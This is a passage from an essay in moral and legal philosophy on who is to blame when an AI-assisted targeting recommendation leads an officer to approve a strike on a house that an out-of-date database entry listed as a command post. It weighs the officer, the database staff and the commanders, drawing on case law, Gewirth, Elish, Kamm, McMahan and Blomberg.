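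An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes what a commander approving a strike may face. At 0247 he receives a recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94, based on sixteen hours of surveillance analysis by people he has never met. He has ninety seconds to decide, and his legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. The article says he still bears command responsibility for recommendations he did not build or review and cannot fully audit.

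The most exclusive wording comes from an industry white paper, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), produced by the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. It says the human should remain "the final and sole decision-maker". That does not make the human the only one to blame, and the white paper ties accountability for errors to a principle of traceability that involves designers and developers as well as operators.

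These statements place responsibility on the approver, or at least on some human, and absolve only the machine. Absolving the database staff would require a separate argument.

### The power to refuse

Near its end, the article on The Cove tells the commander, "You can say no." By the time the officer receives the nomination of the house, the analysts, the database staff and the programmers have finished their work. He can still save the family by refusing, and he needs nobody's permission. The people before him could only make a wrongful strike more or less likely, whereas his refusal would have prevented this one. If people are answerable for outcomes in proportion to their power over them, the officer is the most answerable.

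The argument is hard to resist in Knowing, where the officer has the power to stop the strike and an overwhelming reason to use it. In Careless, the reason is on a satellite image that he could check in ten minutes but does not open. The argument still works there because he also had the power to find the reason.

Misled is different because nothing the officer could have looked at distinguished this house from a real command post. He could have refused the nomination, but only on a whim, as he could any other. The power to refuse makes a person blameworthy only if he has, or could get, a reason to use it. To be sure of sparing the family, he would have had to reject every nomination that looked equally sound, and someone who thinks he should do that objects to the whole bombing campaign rather than to his approval.

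Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, similarly argued at the UN talks that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). On this view, an officer who had the formal power to refuse a strike but little real ability to do so would be less responsible for it. Finding out whether real approvers are in that position requires evidence about how people defer to machines.

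To clear anyone else, the argument would also have to show that the last person able to prevent a harm bears all the blame for it. English and American courts once reasoned this way. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man had left his donkey on the highway with its forefeet tied, and a wagon going too fast ran it down. The owner's carelessness would normally have defeated his claim, but he won because the wagon driver could still have avoided the animal. The rule that grew from the case, known as "last clear chance", put the whole loss on whoever had the final opportunity to prevent it. Judges favoured the rule largely because the law of the time had no way to divide a loss, so a careless claimant would otherwise get nothing. Most jurisdictions dropped it once legislatures and courts allowed damages to be divided according to fault.

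The database staff also had an opportunity to prevent the strike, though it ended before the officer's began. A single review of the entry, at any time after the militia left, would have kept the house off the list.

### The duty that comes with the post

The approver has accepted a post whose purpose is to judge each strike before it happens, and the crew fires because it trusts that he has done so. "The system recommended it" is therefore a poor excuse, since his job was to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Filler thinks that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. He also thinks that commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

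The argument is strongest in the Careless case. The approver is at fault for not opening the satellite image because looking at it was his job. A civilian or an officer in another unit who never opened it did nothing wrong. In the Knowing case, the approver betrays his post outright.

Filler illustrates the duty with a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy removes her from command. Filler adds that leaders lose their posts for failing to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure. The captain trained her crew and set its routines, so she may well have been at fault before she went to bed. An approver on a night shift usually has no such authority over the database staff, so the captain's case may not justify holding the officer in Misled to the same standard regardless of what he knew.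 The commander who set up the targeting process resembles the captain most, and that commander is an upstream contributor.

An officer can also "answer for" a strike in two ways. He may have to give an account of it, to an inquiry or to the family's relatives, or he may deserve blame for it. His post requires him to give an account whatever he knew. For blame, it matters whether he did the job properly. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system. The officer in Misled did rely on it reasonably, because no available check would have revealed the error.

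The argument also applies to the database staff, whose jobs included reviewing old entries. If accepting a job makes the officer answerable for doing it badly, it makes the staff answerable for doing theirs badly too.

### One person to answer

Targeting with software involves many small steps, and Filler fears that everyone who performs one will feel like a technical contributor rather than someone taking part in a killing. The staff may not check an old entry because they expect the officer to, while the officer approves the nomination because he assumes the staff already checked it. Naming one person in advance as responsible prevents this, because he knows that the inquiry will start with him and that he can't blame anyone else, so he has every reason to check the entry himself.

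The Cove proposes a drill that would work this way. Before a strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and a flag about where the data came from. The commander would acknowledge each item aloud before authorising anything. He could not claim afterwards that nobody had warned him about the data. (For riskier strikes the same article would also require a second authority's agreement, so its confidence in a single answerable person has limits.)

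The threat of sole blame works well on the officers in Knowing and Careless, who could respond by refusing or by checking. It does no good with the officer in Misled, who could protect himself only by turning down sound nominations too. The people who could have prevented the strike he approved have been told that the blame will fall on somebody else.

An officer who spends ten minutes checking each of a hundred nominations needs almost seventeen hours. If a clerk had spent an hour reviewing the entry for the house, the correction would have protected every officer who later relied on it. Economists of law, following Guido Calabresi, often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent a harm with the least effort or expense, and for stale records that is more likely to be the database staff. Where care by both the staff and the officer would help, both need a reason to take it. The case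 for one answerable person is a case for making sure that somebody can't pass the question on, and an army can do that without promising anyone else immunity.

The incentives that punishment creates also don't establish blame. If punishing the officer in Misled made every other approver more careful, that would be a reason to punish him, but it would not show that he had done anything to deserve it.

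### Gewirth's intervening action

The arguments from power, duty and incentive lack a principle that removes responsibility from earlier contributors. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth supplied one, though he was not writing about war. In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), he argued that some rights hold whatever the consequences, so he needed to explain why a person who respects such a right is not to blame for the disaster that follows.

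In Gewirth's example, as Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) describes it, terrorists credibly threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse because his mother has an absolute right that he not do this to her. The obvious objection is that thousands of people in the city also have a right to life, which Abrams violates by refusing.

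Gewirth argued that the terrorists, not Abrams, are responsible for the deaths in the city, because it explodes only if they choose to blow it up. He rejected several familiar replies. One was that Abrams would intend his mother's death but only foresee the deaths in the city. Another was that he would kill her but merely let the others die. A third was that torturing his mother would fail to respect her, whereas refusing would not disrespect the people in the city.

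The general version is the *principle of the intervening action*. Suppose A's act or omission leads to a harm to C, but only through a later act by B. Under the principle, A is not morally responsible for the harm if B knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth's reasons were that B's act is the more direct cause of the harm and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

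The principle resembles Hart and Honoré's legal rule but is explicitly about moral responsibility. In the case of the house, A is the database staff, B is the officer and C is the family. In Knowing, the officer knows who lives there and approves the strike anyway, so the staff bear no moral responsibility for the deaths, though they may still deserve criticism for neglecting their records. The principle also explains why responsibility does not pass to the crew, who act after the officer but do not know whom they are killing.

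In Misled, the officer lacks the relevant knowledge and is not reckless, so the principle does not relieve the staff. The result in Careless depends on whether the officer is reckless, which usually means taking an unjustified risk that one is aware of. An officer who suspects that the entry is out of date and skips the check to save time is reckless. If he never thinks about the age of the entry, he is only negligent, and his negligence does not relieve the staff.

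Even for the reckless officer, whether Gewirth's principle relieves the staff depends on how his wording is read. He described the later person as one "who knows the relevant circumstances of his action and who intends" the harm, "or who produces" it "through recklessness". If the knowledge requirement applies to both intent and recklessness, somebody has to decide whether suspecting that the entry is old counts as knowing the relevant circumstances. If it applies only to intent, recklessness is enough by itself, and the principle relieves the staff in a case where the legal rule probably would not.

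The principle is also too broad as worded, because it would clear a person who hires a killer. It needs Hart and Honoré's exception for people who act in concert.

### When the demand is trivial

In *Gewirth's absolutism*, a set of teaching notes, Green (2007) changed the example so that Abrams refuses a much less important demand, and concluded that the principle would not give the right result in that case.

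Suppose the terrorists will spare the city if Abrams takes off his hat. He believes them but keeps it on because he dislikes being told what to do, and they blow up the city. As before, the terrorists know the circumstances and intend the deaths, so the principle implies that Abrams has no moral responsibility for those deaths. Hardly anyone would accept that. Abrams seemed excused in the original case because the terrorists demanded something horrific, and that is not part of the principle.

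Green also asked what happens if Abrams gives in and tortures his mother, and again found that the principle fails. If the terrorists are treated as the earlier contributors, their threat leads to the mother's death through Abrams, who knows what he is doing and intends to kill her. The principle would then relieve the terrorists of responsibility for a killing they forced on him. A commander who bullies an officer into approving a strike on an occupied house could claim the same protection.

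A defender might answer the example of the hat by limiting the principle to people who were entitled to act as they did. Abrams is entitled to refuse to torture his mother but has no comparable claim to keep his hat on when lives depend on it. This gets both cases right, but the principle can then no longer support Gewirth's argument that the duty not to torture still holds when the city is threatened. If it applies only to people already known to be entitled to refuse, it can't help to prove that Abrams is one of them. It also wouldn't help the database staff, who were not entitled to neglect the entry.

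The better reply is that Abrams commits a serious wrong by keeping his hat on, because he could save thousands of people by taking it off and would lose nothing. But refusing to prevent a massacre is different from committing one, and only the terrorists are to blame for the killings. This reply is consistent with the principle, and it matches the claim that the staff are to blame for their neglect while only the officer is to blame for the deaths.

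This separation seems less convincing for the man with the hat, though, because he knew the deaths would follow, and they are the only reason keeping his hat on was monstrous rather than rude. The database staff neglected a record and should have foreseen a mistaken strike, but they had no reason to expect that an officer would learn the truth and kill the family anyway. In Knowing, then, the officer is plausibly to blame for the deaths and the staff for bad record-keeping. A commander who expected officers to approve strikes on houses they knew were occupied, and could have stopped this with one order, is more like the man who kept his hat on.

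### Accepting responsibility in advance

In Misled the officer has done nothing wrong, which is a problem for the view that he should take the blame. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens offered a possible solution in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). They were writing about robots that choose their own targets. Mistakes by such robots might leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems due although nobody meets the conditions for it. They proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the robots do. This "blank check" would hold even if only the agreement connected that person to the harm. In return, the person would enjoy the prestige of the office.

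People take on responsibilities by agreeing to them. A guarantor promises to repay a loan if the borrower defaults, and some government ministers expect to resign over failures they knew nothing about. Someone who freely signs such an agreement can't complain of being singled out afterwards, and has a strong motive to see the system tested before signing.

But agreeing to bear a penalty doesn't make a person blameworthy. A guarantor who pays a borrower's debt has not defaulted, and a man allowed to serve his brother's sentence for theft would not become a thief. Blame depends on what a person did and on what he knew or cared about at the time, and such an agreement changes neither. The officer in Misled might owe the family's relatives an explanation and his resignation because he had promised both, and still not deserve blame for the deaths.

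Champagne and Tonkens could reply that signing is itself an act. A general who signs for a system he knows is untested may well deserve blame for the people it kills, but he deserves it for putting the system into use. He would deserve just as much if he had fielded it without signing anything. The officer in Knowing and Careless is also already at fault, and an earlier promise could do little more than spell out his duty.

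The proposal also seems to fit the commander who brought the software into service better than the officer who approves the strike on the house. Champagne and Tonkens wanted someone senior enough for the prestige to be a fair exchange for accepting blame, and the approving officer is working a shift with delegated authority.

An agreement that whoever approves the strike answers for it cannot clear the others involved. A lender can release a borrower and accept a new debtor because the debt is the lender's to forgive. An officer and his army cannot transfer the blame for a family's deaths this way, because the relatives never agreed to blame only him. If they learn that nobody had reviewed the entry for years, his signature gives them no reason to stop blaming the people whose job was to review it.

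## The view that a misinformed approval passes blame back

The officer in Misled thought he was approving a strike on a command post. He never chose to kill a family, and some people conclude that the blame belongs with whoever gave him a false picture of the house. Their argument has five steps:

1. Under the legal rule, a later person's act relieves earlier contributors only if it is free, deliberate and informed.
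2. The officer did not know that a family lived in the house, so his approval was not informed.
3. He meant to destroy a command post, so he did not deliberately kill the family.
4. His approval therefore fails two of the rule's conditions, and the causal link between the database staff's neglect and the deaths stands.
5. The staff were at fault for not reviewing the entry, so they may be to blame for the deaths as well as for bad record-keeping.

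The last step is only that the staff *may* be to blame, because an unbroken causal link does not make anyone blameworthy. "Passing back" is also imprecise, because the staff were already at fault before the officer saw the nomination, and on this view his mistaken approval does not relieve them.

### Informed about what?

Nobody who makes a decision knows everything about it. The officer knows how powerful the missile is and that it will kill whoever is inside the building. He may wrongly believe that fifty militiamen use the command post when only thirty do, but that mistake would hardly matter, since he would think either number justified the strike. His mistake about the family matters because it removes the whole reason for the strike.

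An officer can also meet the condition of intention without meeting the condition of information. Suppose the nomination includes a warning that the blast will kill a night watchman next door, and the officer accepts that death in order to destroy the command post. The missile kills the watchman and the family. A jury could find that the officer intended the watchman's death, because he foresaw it as virtually certain. But he was not properly informed about that death either, since he thought the strike would bring a military advantage and it brought none. He neither intended the family's deaths nor was properly informed about them.

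An officer who would have approved the strike even if he had known about the family is harder to classify. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that someone who does harm through ignorance acts against his will only if he regrets it afterwards. An officer who feels no regret when he learns who was in the house fails that test, and his indifference deserves blame. He would have approved killing the family, but he never faced that decision, so his approval was still uninformed.

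### The nurse and the laudanum

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, if a man gives a parcel bomb to an unsuspecting courier and it kills the recipient as he hoped, he is guilty of murder, just as if he had delivered it himself, and the courier is guilty of no crime.

The classic English example is *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son George, who was in the care of a nurse, Sarah Stephens. According to LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, a student summary of the case under a mistaken title, Michael gave Stephens about an ounce of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine and that the baby should have a teaspoonful every night. Stephens thought he did not need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave George the poison. Michael argued that this child, not she, had caused the death. Legum's *R.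 v. Michael 173 ER 867* records that the court held Michael had caused it.

This goes further than the case of the bomb. Michael had picked a nurse to give the poison, but a child who had no place in the plan gave it instead. The poison still killed the person she meant to kill, and nobody who understood what was in the bottle had chosen to use it. An analyst who hated the family could use the officer in the same way by entering their house in the database as a command post. So could an enemy agent who broke into the database to provoke an atrocity.

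A deceiver can remain fully guilty even when the person he deceives is also at fault. Suppose a man hands his friend a loaded gun, says it holds blanks, and urges him to frighten someone the friend knows has a weak heart. The friend fires, and the live round kills the victim. The friend is guilty of manslaughter, because even firing a blank would have been unlawful and dangerous. Since *R v Howe* (1987), English courts can convict the liar of murder. By the same reasoning, a lying analyst would be no less guilty because the officer in Careless failed to open a satellite image.

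### Committing a crime through another person

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains a broader version of this idea. Article 25(3)(a) covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", as quoted in Ambos's *Article 25 Individual criminal responsibility*. For a long time, the draft treaty covered only crimes committed through people who were not criminally responsible. The final wording also covers a leader who commits a crime through a guilty subordinate, and both can be principals.

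The court has described the person behind such a crime as having "control over the will" of those who carry it out, according to Case Matrix Network, an online guide to international criminal law. A person can gain that control through threats or deception. In 2008, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, judges accepted that a leader can also have it by running an organisation whose members obey almost automatically, because anyone who refuses will be replaced.

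This matters most for Knowing, where the English rule can clear people earlier in the chain. But under Article 25, a commander who controlled the officer's will would also be guilty, however guilty the officer was. The United States has not joined the court, so the article is more useful here as a principle than as a basis for charging American officers. That principle contradicts the idea that a guilty approver must absorb the blame of the person who directed him.

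### When nobody lied

Both doctrines need a guilty principal, and the strike on the house may not have one. Case Matrix Network explains that to convict someone of a crime committed through another person, the prosecution must show that he himself fulfils every element of the crime, which for murder includes the intention. Catherine Michael wanted her son dead, but nobody wanted the family dead. The database staff were only careless, the software has no intentions, and the people who built it were trying to find command posts. Innocent agency can explain why the officer in Misled is not guilty of murder, but it does not make anyone else guilty of it.

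The nomination could also have been presented deceptively. Suppose the supplier told the army that the ranking took the age of each entry into account, knowing that it did not. The supplier has deceived the officer, but to sell software. That is not the mother's crime, though it may be fraud and, if people die, a serious kind of negligence.

A commander could come closer if he learned that one entry in ten was out of date and said nothing to the approvers because a warning would slow them down. He would not know which houses were wrongly listed, but over several hundred strikes he could be practically certain that families would die because officers believed the entries. The defense that every army accepts some errors is sometimes fair, but it is much weaker when he has hidden the error rate from the only people who could act on it.

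Without such a commander, the defender must rely on the five-step argument, which requires only an unbroken causal link and some fault earlier in the chain. Carelessness is enough fault for moral blame and for liability in negligence. But the officer's honest mistake cannot make the staff's carelessness any worse. The staff deserve blame for neglecting a dangerous job, but far less than Catherine Michael deserved.

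### Approval as a planned step

A second argument for keeping upstream contributors in the causal chain applies even when nobody deceives the approving officer. Suppose the commander who set up the process expects officers to approve ninety-nine nominations in a hundred, so he allows two minutes for each and has the crews ready before any approval arrives. The approval is then one step in carrying out his plan, much like the crew's loading of the coordinates. Because it nearly always comes, it looks more like the breeze in Hart and Honoré's forest fire than like the stranger with the petrol.

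After *Kennedy*, foreseeability is not enough by itself, so this argument helps only in Misled and Careless, where the approval already fails other conditions. If courts accepted Cherkassky's criticism of that ruling and gave foreseeability more weight, the commander might remain in the chain even in Knowing.

A high approval rate also doesn't show by itself that approval is a formality. If ninety-nine nominations in a hundred are sound, a careful officer will approve ninety-nine. An army could test the officer's review by slipping false nominations into the list and counting how many are approved. The planners' arrangements for rejected targets would also be useful evidence. If rejecting one target would disrupt the whole day's schedule, the planners probably did not expect rejections.

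Simpson imagines an extreme case in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. A ship's gun has to hit a thousand incoming targets within five seconds, at a range of no more than 500 metres, and fires only while an operator holds down a button. He adapted it from the Phalanx, a naval gun that already defends ships against missiles. The operator formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them. Holding her liable for mistakes might suit a navy by protecting the institution, but Simpson thinks it would exploit her.

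Simpson makes a similar argument about commanders who take advice from AI. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that shocked expert commentators. The program estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in ten thousand, and later commentary suggested that the move won the game. If a military system recommends an equally strange plan, such as sending a tank where infantry would normally go, the commander cannot tell from the plan whether it is brilliant or mistaken. She can rely only on the system's general record, and judging that record is mainly the job of the people who brought the system into service. Simpson concludes that if she follows the guidance for using the system, she escapes blame for the result but also loses her claim to praise if the plan works. Any blame is most likely to fall on those who authorised and regulate the system.

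This reasoning supports excusing the officer in Misled, but not the officer in Careless, who could have checked the system's output. Simpson's conclusion also applies only to officers who followed the guidance, so it would not cover an officer who was instructed to open the latest image and did not.

Simpson extends his conclusion to ordinary recommendations, the kind a human planner might have made, but it is less convincing there. He excused the commander because she could not judge the plan for herself. When she can judge a recommendation, other people's certification of the system is not enough reason for her to stop using her judgement.

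### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to the person closest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having only limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because other valves had stayed closed since a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

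The operators had no direct reading of the water level either. They judged it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

One Associated Press report ran under the headline "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident" and mentioned only at the end that poorly designed control rooms make it hard for operators to work out what is happening. Elish adds that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters, and that workers had orders to cut corners when testing the valves to save time and money. Like the officer in Misled, the operators acted on a false picture after other people had left a job undone, and the public looked first at the operators because they had been the last to touch the controls.

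When Elish writes that human operators "absorb" responsibility in such cases, she means that they attract public blame, often unfairly. This does not settle how much blame they deserve. She accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and they had some control, even if it was limited. A handful of famous accidents also does not show how often operators take the blame for failures of this kind.

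Her counterexample suggests when this is likely to happen. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. By the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain. If those differences explain the outcome, the officer is most likely to take too much blame when news of a strike breaks quickly and he had some warning that looks obvious in hindsight, which fits Careless better than Misled.

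### Acting on someone else's behalf

The philosopher Frances Kamm went further and argued that blame can pass back from a person who knows exactly what he is doing. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she started from Bernard Williams's example of a traveller named Jim, who comes upon an army captain about to execute twenty innocent prisoners. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one.

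McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, explains Kamm's view that if Jim accepts the captain's offer, all the blame for the death passes to the captain, because Jim is acting as his substitute. Kamm contrasts this with a version in which Jim watches from a distance with a device that reads the captain's mind. He learns that the captain would free nineteen prisoners if someone killed one, and he shoots without being asked. She thinks some of the responsibility then stays with Jim. She also thinks that when a lawyer evicts a poor tenant on behalf of a landlord, the landlord alone is to blame for the harm. If she is right, an officer who approves a strike on behalf of his commander might pass all the blame to the commander, even in Knowing.

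McMahan objects that Kamm gives no principle for deciding who started the events that led to the killing. The captain might say within Jim's hearing that he would free the others if only someone would shoot one, much as Henry II is supposed to have wished aloud that someone would rid him of Thomas Becket. It is unclear whether the captain's remark is an offer. There would be similar doubts about a commander who tells a room of officers that he wants the target list cleared by morning.

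Kamm's view also implies that the captain can decide who gets the blame by choosing whether to speak first, which McMahan finds hard to believe. And it gives Jim a reason to wait for an offer even if the captain is losing patience and may soon demand two deaths instead of one. McMahan sees no such reason, since Jim would be shooting to save as many people as he can either way. McMahan suggests that Jim may deserve no blame even when nobody has asked him to shoot.

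McMahan's answer about the lawyer is the most useful one for the officer. He thinks the eviction is wrong whoever carries it out. The landlord has a right not to be stopped but no moral permission to evict the tenant, so he has none to give the lawyer. If the lawyer escapes blame, it is because the demands of his profession excuse him, not because his blame has moved to the landlord.

That seems the better account, and on it we don't need to say that blame transfers in Misled, because the officer's ignorance is enough to excuse him. In Knowing he doesn't have that excuse. He also lacks Jim's justification, because killing the family saves nobody. His professional role is a poor excuse too, because an approver's job includes refusing such strikes.

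McMahan suspects that some people who appeal to this kind of transfer do so in bad faith. He mentions commanders who persuade themselves that they may attack a civilian area because the people who fired from it will be responsible for the dead. He also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which some volunteers were reluctant to give a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks, but continued once the experimenter said he was responsible. Approvers might likewise be more willing to approve strikes if their army told them that the software's designers were to blame for errors.

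### Culpable ignorance

An officer who knows that the evidence is thin and approves anyway makes a choice that the officer in Misled never had. Suppose that in Careless the nomination gives no date for the last review, and the officer notices. He does not know that a family lives in the house, but he knows that he cannot be sure who lives there. He could find out in ten minutes but decides not to. He knows the risk and takes it deliberately. Excusing him as misinformed would let him benefit from his own decision not to look.

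*Culpable ignorance* means not knowing something that one could and should have found out. The philosopher Holly Smith's 1983 article "Culpable Ignorance" discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its sight. He has not kept up with his medical journals, so he does not know that this is dangerous. Smith separates the earlier failure, which left him ignorant, from the later act, which did the harm. When the doctor turns on the oxygen, he is doing what he believes is best for the baby.

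Some philosophers trace the blame for such a harm back to the earlier failure. On their view, the doctor is to blame for the baby's injury because he is to blame for the ignorance that led to it, as long as he could have foreseen that kind of harm. Others reply that he was already fully at fault when he failed to read the journals. They argue that an equally lazy doctor whose patients never needed oxygen would be just as bad, since the two differ only in luck.

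Tracing is easier to defend for the officer than for the doctor. The doctor neglected his reading in general, perhaps years before he met the baby. The officer leaves one image of the target building unopened minutes before approving the strike, and he knows it would help him make that decision. It would be artificial to blame him for skipping the check but not for the deaths.

How much blame returns to him depends on why he left the image closed. If he feared it would stop the strike, he is hardly better than the officer in Knowing. English courts often treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it. A court that did so here might count his approval as informed, which would help the database staff.

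If the officer was reckless, he deserves serious blame, though less than someone who chose to kill a family. If he never thought about how old the entry was, philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame at all. Gideon Rosen has argued that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if their ignorance goes back to an earlier choice they knew was wrong. An officer who had never knowingly neglected his duties would then have an excuse. But people also blame each other for failing to notice things that anyone who cared enough would have noticed. It is especially hard to excuse an approver on the grounds that he never thought to ask who was in the building.

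Someone who skips a check is not always to blame for the deaths that follow. If the officer in Misled had also left the latest image unopened, he would deserve the same criticism for carelessness as the officer in Careless. But the image would have shown him nothing unusual, so he would have approved the strike even after looking, and the deaths would not be a result of his carelessness.

The officer in Careless is at fault for his ignorance, and he therefore bears much of the blame he would have borne had he known the truth. The database staff are still to blame too. Unless he deliberately avoided learning the truth, his approval was still uninformed, and their neglect was still a cause of the deaths.

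## The view that blame is shared and not used up

In Careless, the officer and the database staff can both be to blame for the family's deaths. Some philosophers think the same is possible in Knowing, where the officer approves the strike although he knows who lives in the house. On this view, one person's full responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. A bank robber with nine accomplices, for example, is not a tenth as guilty as one who works alone. If that is right, no approval can absorb other people's blame, however free and well informed it is.

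The view does not make everyone in the chain guilty. The analyst who first recorded the house still deserves no blame, and two people who are both to blame may deserve very different amounts. How much the database staff deserve depends on what they did, knew and cared about, and it stays the same even if the officer turns out to be a murderer.

### Williams's defence of the rule

In *Finis for Novus Actus?*, Glanville Williams (1989) defended the rule on intervening acts. He held that only "the final wielder of human autonomy in the matter" is responsible for the result, together with any accomplices, as du Bois-Pedain (2021) recounts in *Novus Actus and Beyond*. He accepted that someone who bribes another person to commit a crime may cause it in fact, but he thought the law should not impute it to the briber. His draft of the rule also required the person who acts later to be guilty of the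 offence in question, so the officer in Misled would not relieve anyone else of responsibility.

Williams saw that his rule gave odd results. Suppose two men, acting separately, each stab a third with intent to murder him, and he bleeds to death from both wounds when he might have survived either wound alone. Under the rule, the second attacker is guilty of murder and the first only of attempted murder. If nobody can prove who struck first, the court cannot convict either of murder. Williams thought the first result might look arbitrary but was tolerable, and he suggested a special provision for the second.

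Someone who thinks blame is shared has no such trouble, because both men stabbed the victim, both wanted him dead, and he died of both wounds. *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester 2017) treats a similar pair of stabbings this way, even if one wound is much worse than the other. Simester also thinks that in the bayonet case, *R v Smith*, both the soldier who stabbed the victim and the medical officer who gave the victim poor treatment could in principle have been guilty of a homicide offence.

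Williams's rule is easier to accept for an attacker than for the database staff in the house case. An attacker whom the rule clears of murder still faces a long prison sentence for attempted murder. The database staff attempted no crime, so if the officer's approval clears them of responsibility for the deaths, the only complaint left against them is about record-keeping.

Du Bois-Pedain points out that courts already hold two people responsible for one death. A criminal court held David Pagett responsible for the death of the girl he used as a shield, even though the police who killed her when they fired back at him were negligent enough to be liable in a civil court. The case gives the shared view only limited support because the police did not mean to kill her, and the officer in Knowing is a harder case.

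She prefers the approach of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who asked how hard the earlier person pushed. If the slightest push was enough, the later person's own character explains most of what he did. If the push was strong enough to make him do something he would otherwise almost certainly have resisted, the act belongs to both of them. Feinberg also thought that the more predictable a reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal link.

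A line on a target list is a very weak reason to kill a family, so the officer's character explains most of the killing in Knowing. A commander who ends the careers of officers who reject nominations puts much more pressure on them to approve. On Feinberg's approach, the staff may bear little responsibility in Knowing because they did little to bring about the officer's decision. His guilt does not reduce theirs.

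### A killing by gun and a killing by conversation

Blomberg (2023) gives the most direct argument that one person's free choice does not reduce the blame of someone who acted earlier, in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*. He compares two ways a man called Stringer might get rid of a man called Mouzone. In the first, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, knowing that the shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him. The second involves Omar, an armed robber who thinks that the person he loved died in a fall. Stringer tells him, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered that person, knowing that there is again a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely chooses to kill.

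Under the legal rule, Omar's choice clears Stringer, but Blomberg argues that morally Stringer is as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired the gun. People directly control only their decisions and the movements of their bodies. If Stringer had pulled the trigger himself, a passing bird could still have stopped the bullet, and he could have done nothing about it. We would blame him for the death anyway, because he intended and foresaw that moving his finger would probably cause it, and it did so in roughly the way he expected. The same is true of his words to Omar, so if he can be blamed for a death he causes by moving his finger, he can also be blamed for one he causes by talking to Omar.

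Omar is also fully to blame. Blomberg uses "fully" to mean that a person has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Two people can each deserve full blame in this sense for the same killing, because it is not a share of a total.

One objection is that Stringer cannot have caused a choice that was up to Omar. Blomberg replies with a poisoning. If Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote, it is up to Omar whether Mouzone lives, but Stringer will still have caused the death if Omar does nothing. Another objection is that killing through a person is less reliable than killing with a gun, since Omar might see a police car and go home. Blomberg answers that a murderer who uses an absurdly fragile machine is no less guilty when it works. He adds that agreements and relations of authority usually make other people's actions quite reliable,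 which is why armies have ranks. (In experiments, Murray and Lombrozo found that people hold a manipulated person less responsible, but that may be because his choice seems weaker.)

Blomberg also notes that the legal philosopher Michael Moore used similar arguments to conclude that the law needs no separate category of liability for accomplices. If people who help or encourage a crime can cause it like anyone else, the ordinary rules already cover them.

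The argument assumes that results affect blame, as in the comparison of the two drunk drivers. Some philosophers reject this and hold people responsible only for what they directly control. That would not support the view that the officer's approval absorbs the blame, because the officer doesn't directly control where the missile lands either. Michael Zimmerman, whose 1985 article "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" belongs to the same debate, has defended an intermediate position, that results affect what people are to blame for but not how much blame they deserve. On that position, the officer's approval could at most change what the database staff are to blame for, and could not reduce how much blame they deserve.

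### If the earlier person was only careless

Blomberg's argument traces blame through a chain of events that Stringer intended to end in Mouzone's death, but nobody who neglected the database entry for the house wanted the family dead. Blomberg thinks a reckless or negligent person can also be responsible for what someone else freely does, though "less than fully" blameworthy. He does not argue for this at length, and he sets aside people who merely failed to act, as the database staff did.

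In Blomberg's main example of negligence, a doctor fails to tell a colleague that a treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect, and the colleague uses it and harms a baby. Blomberg holds the first doctor responsible for what the colleague did. That seems right, but the colleague didn't know about the side effect, so the example resembles Misled. Defenders of the legal rule would agree with Blomberg here, so the example doesn't decide between his view and theirs.

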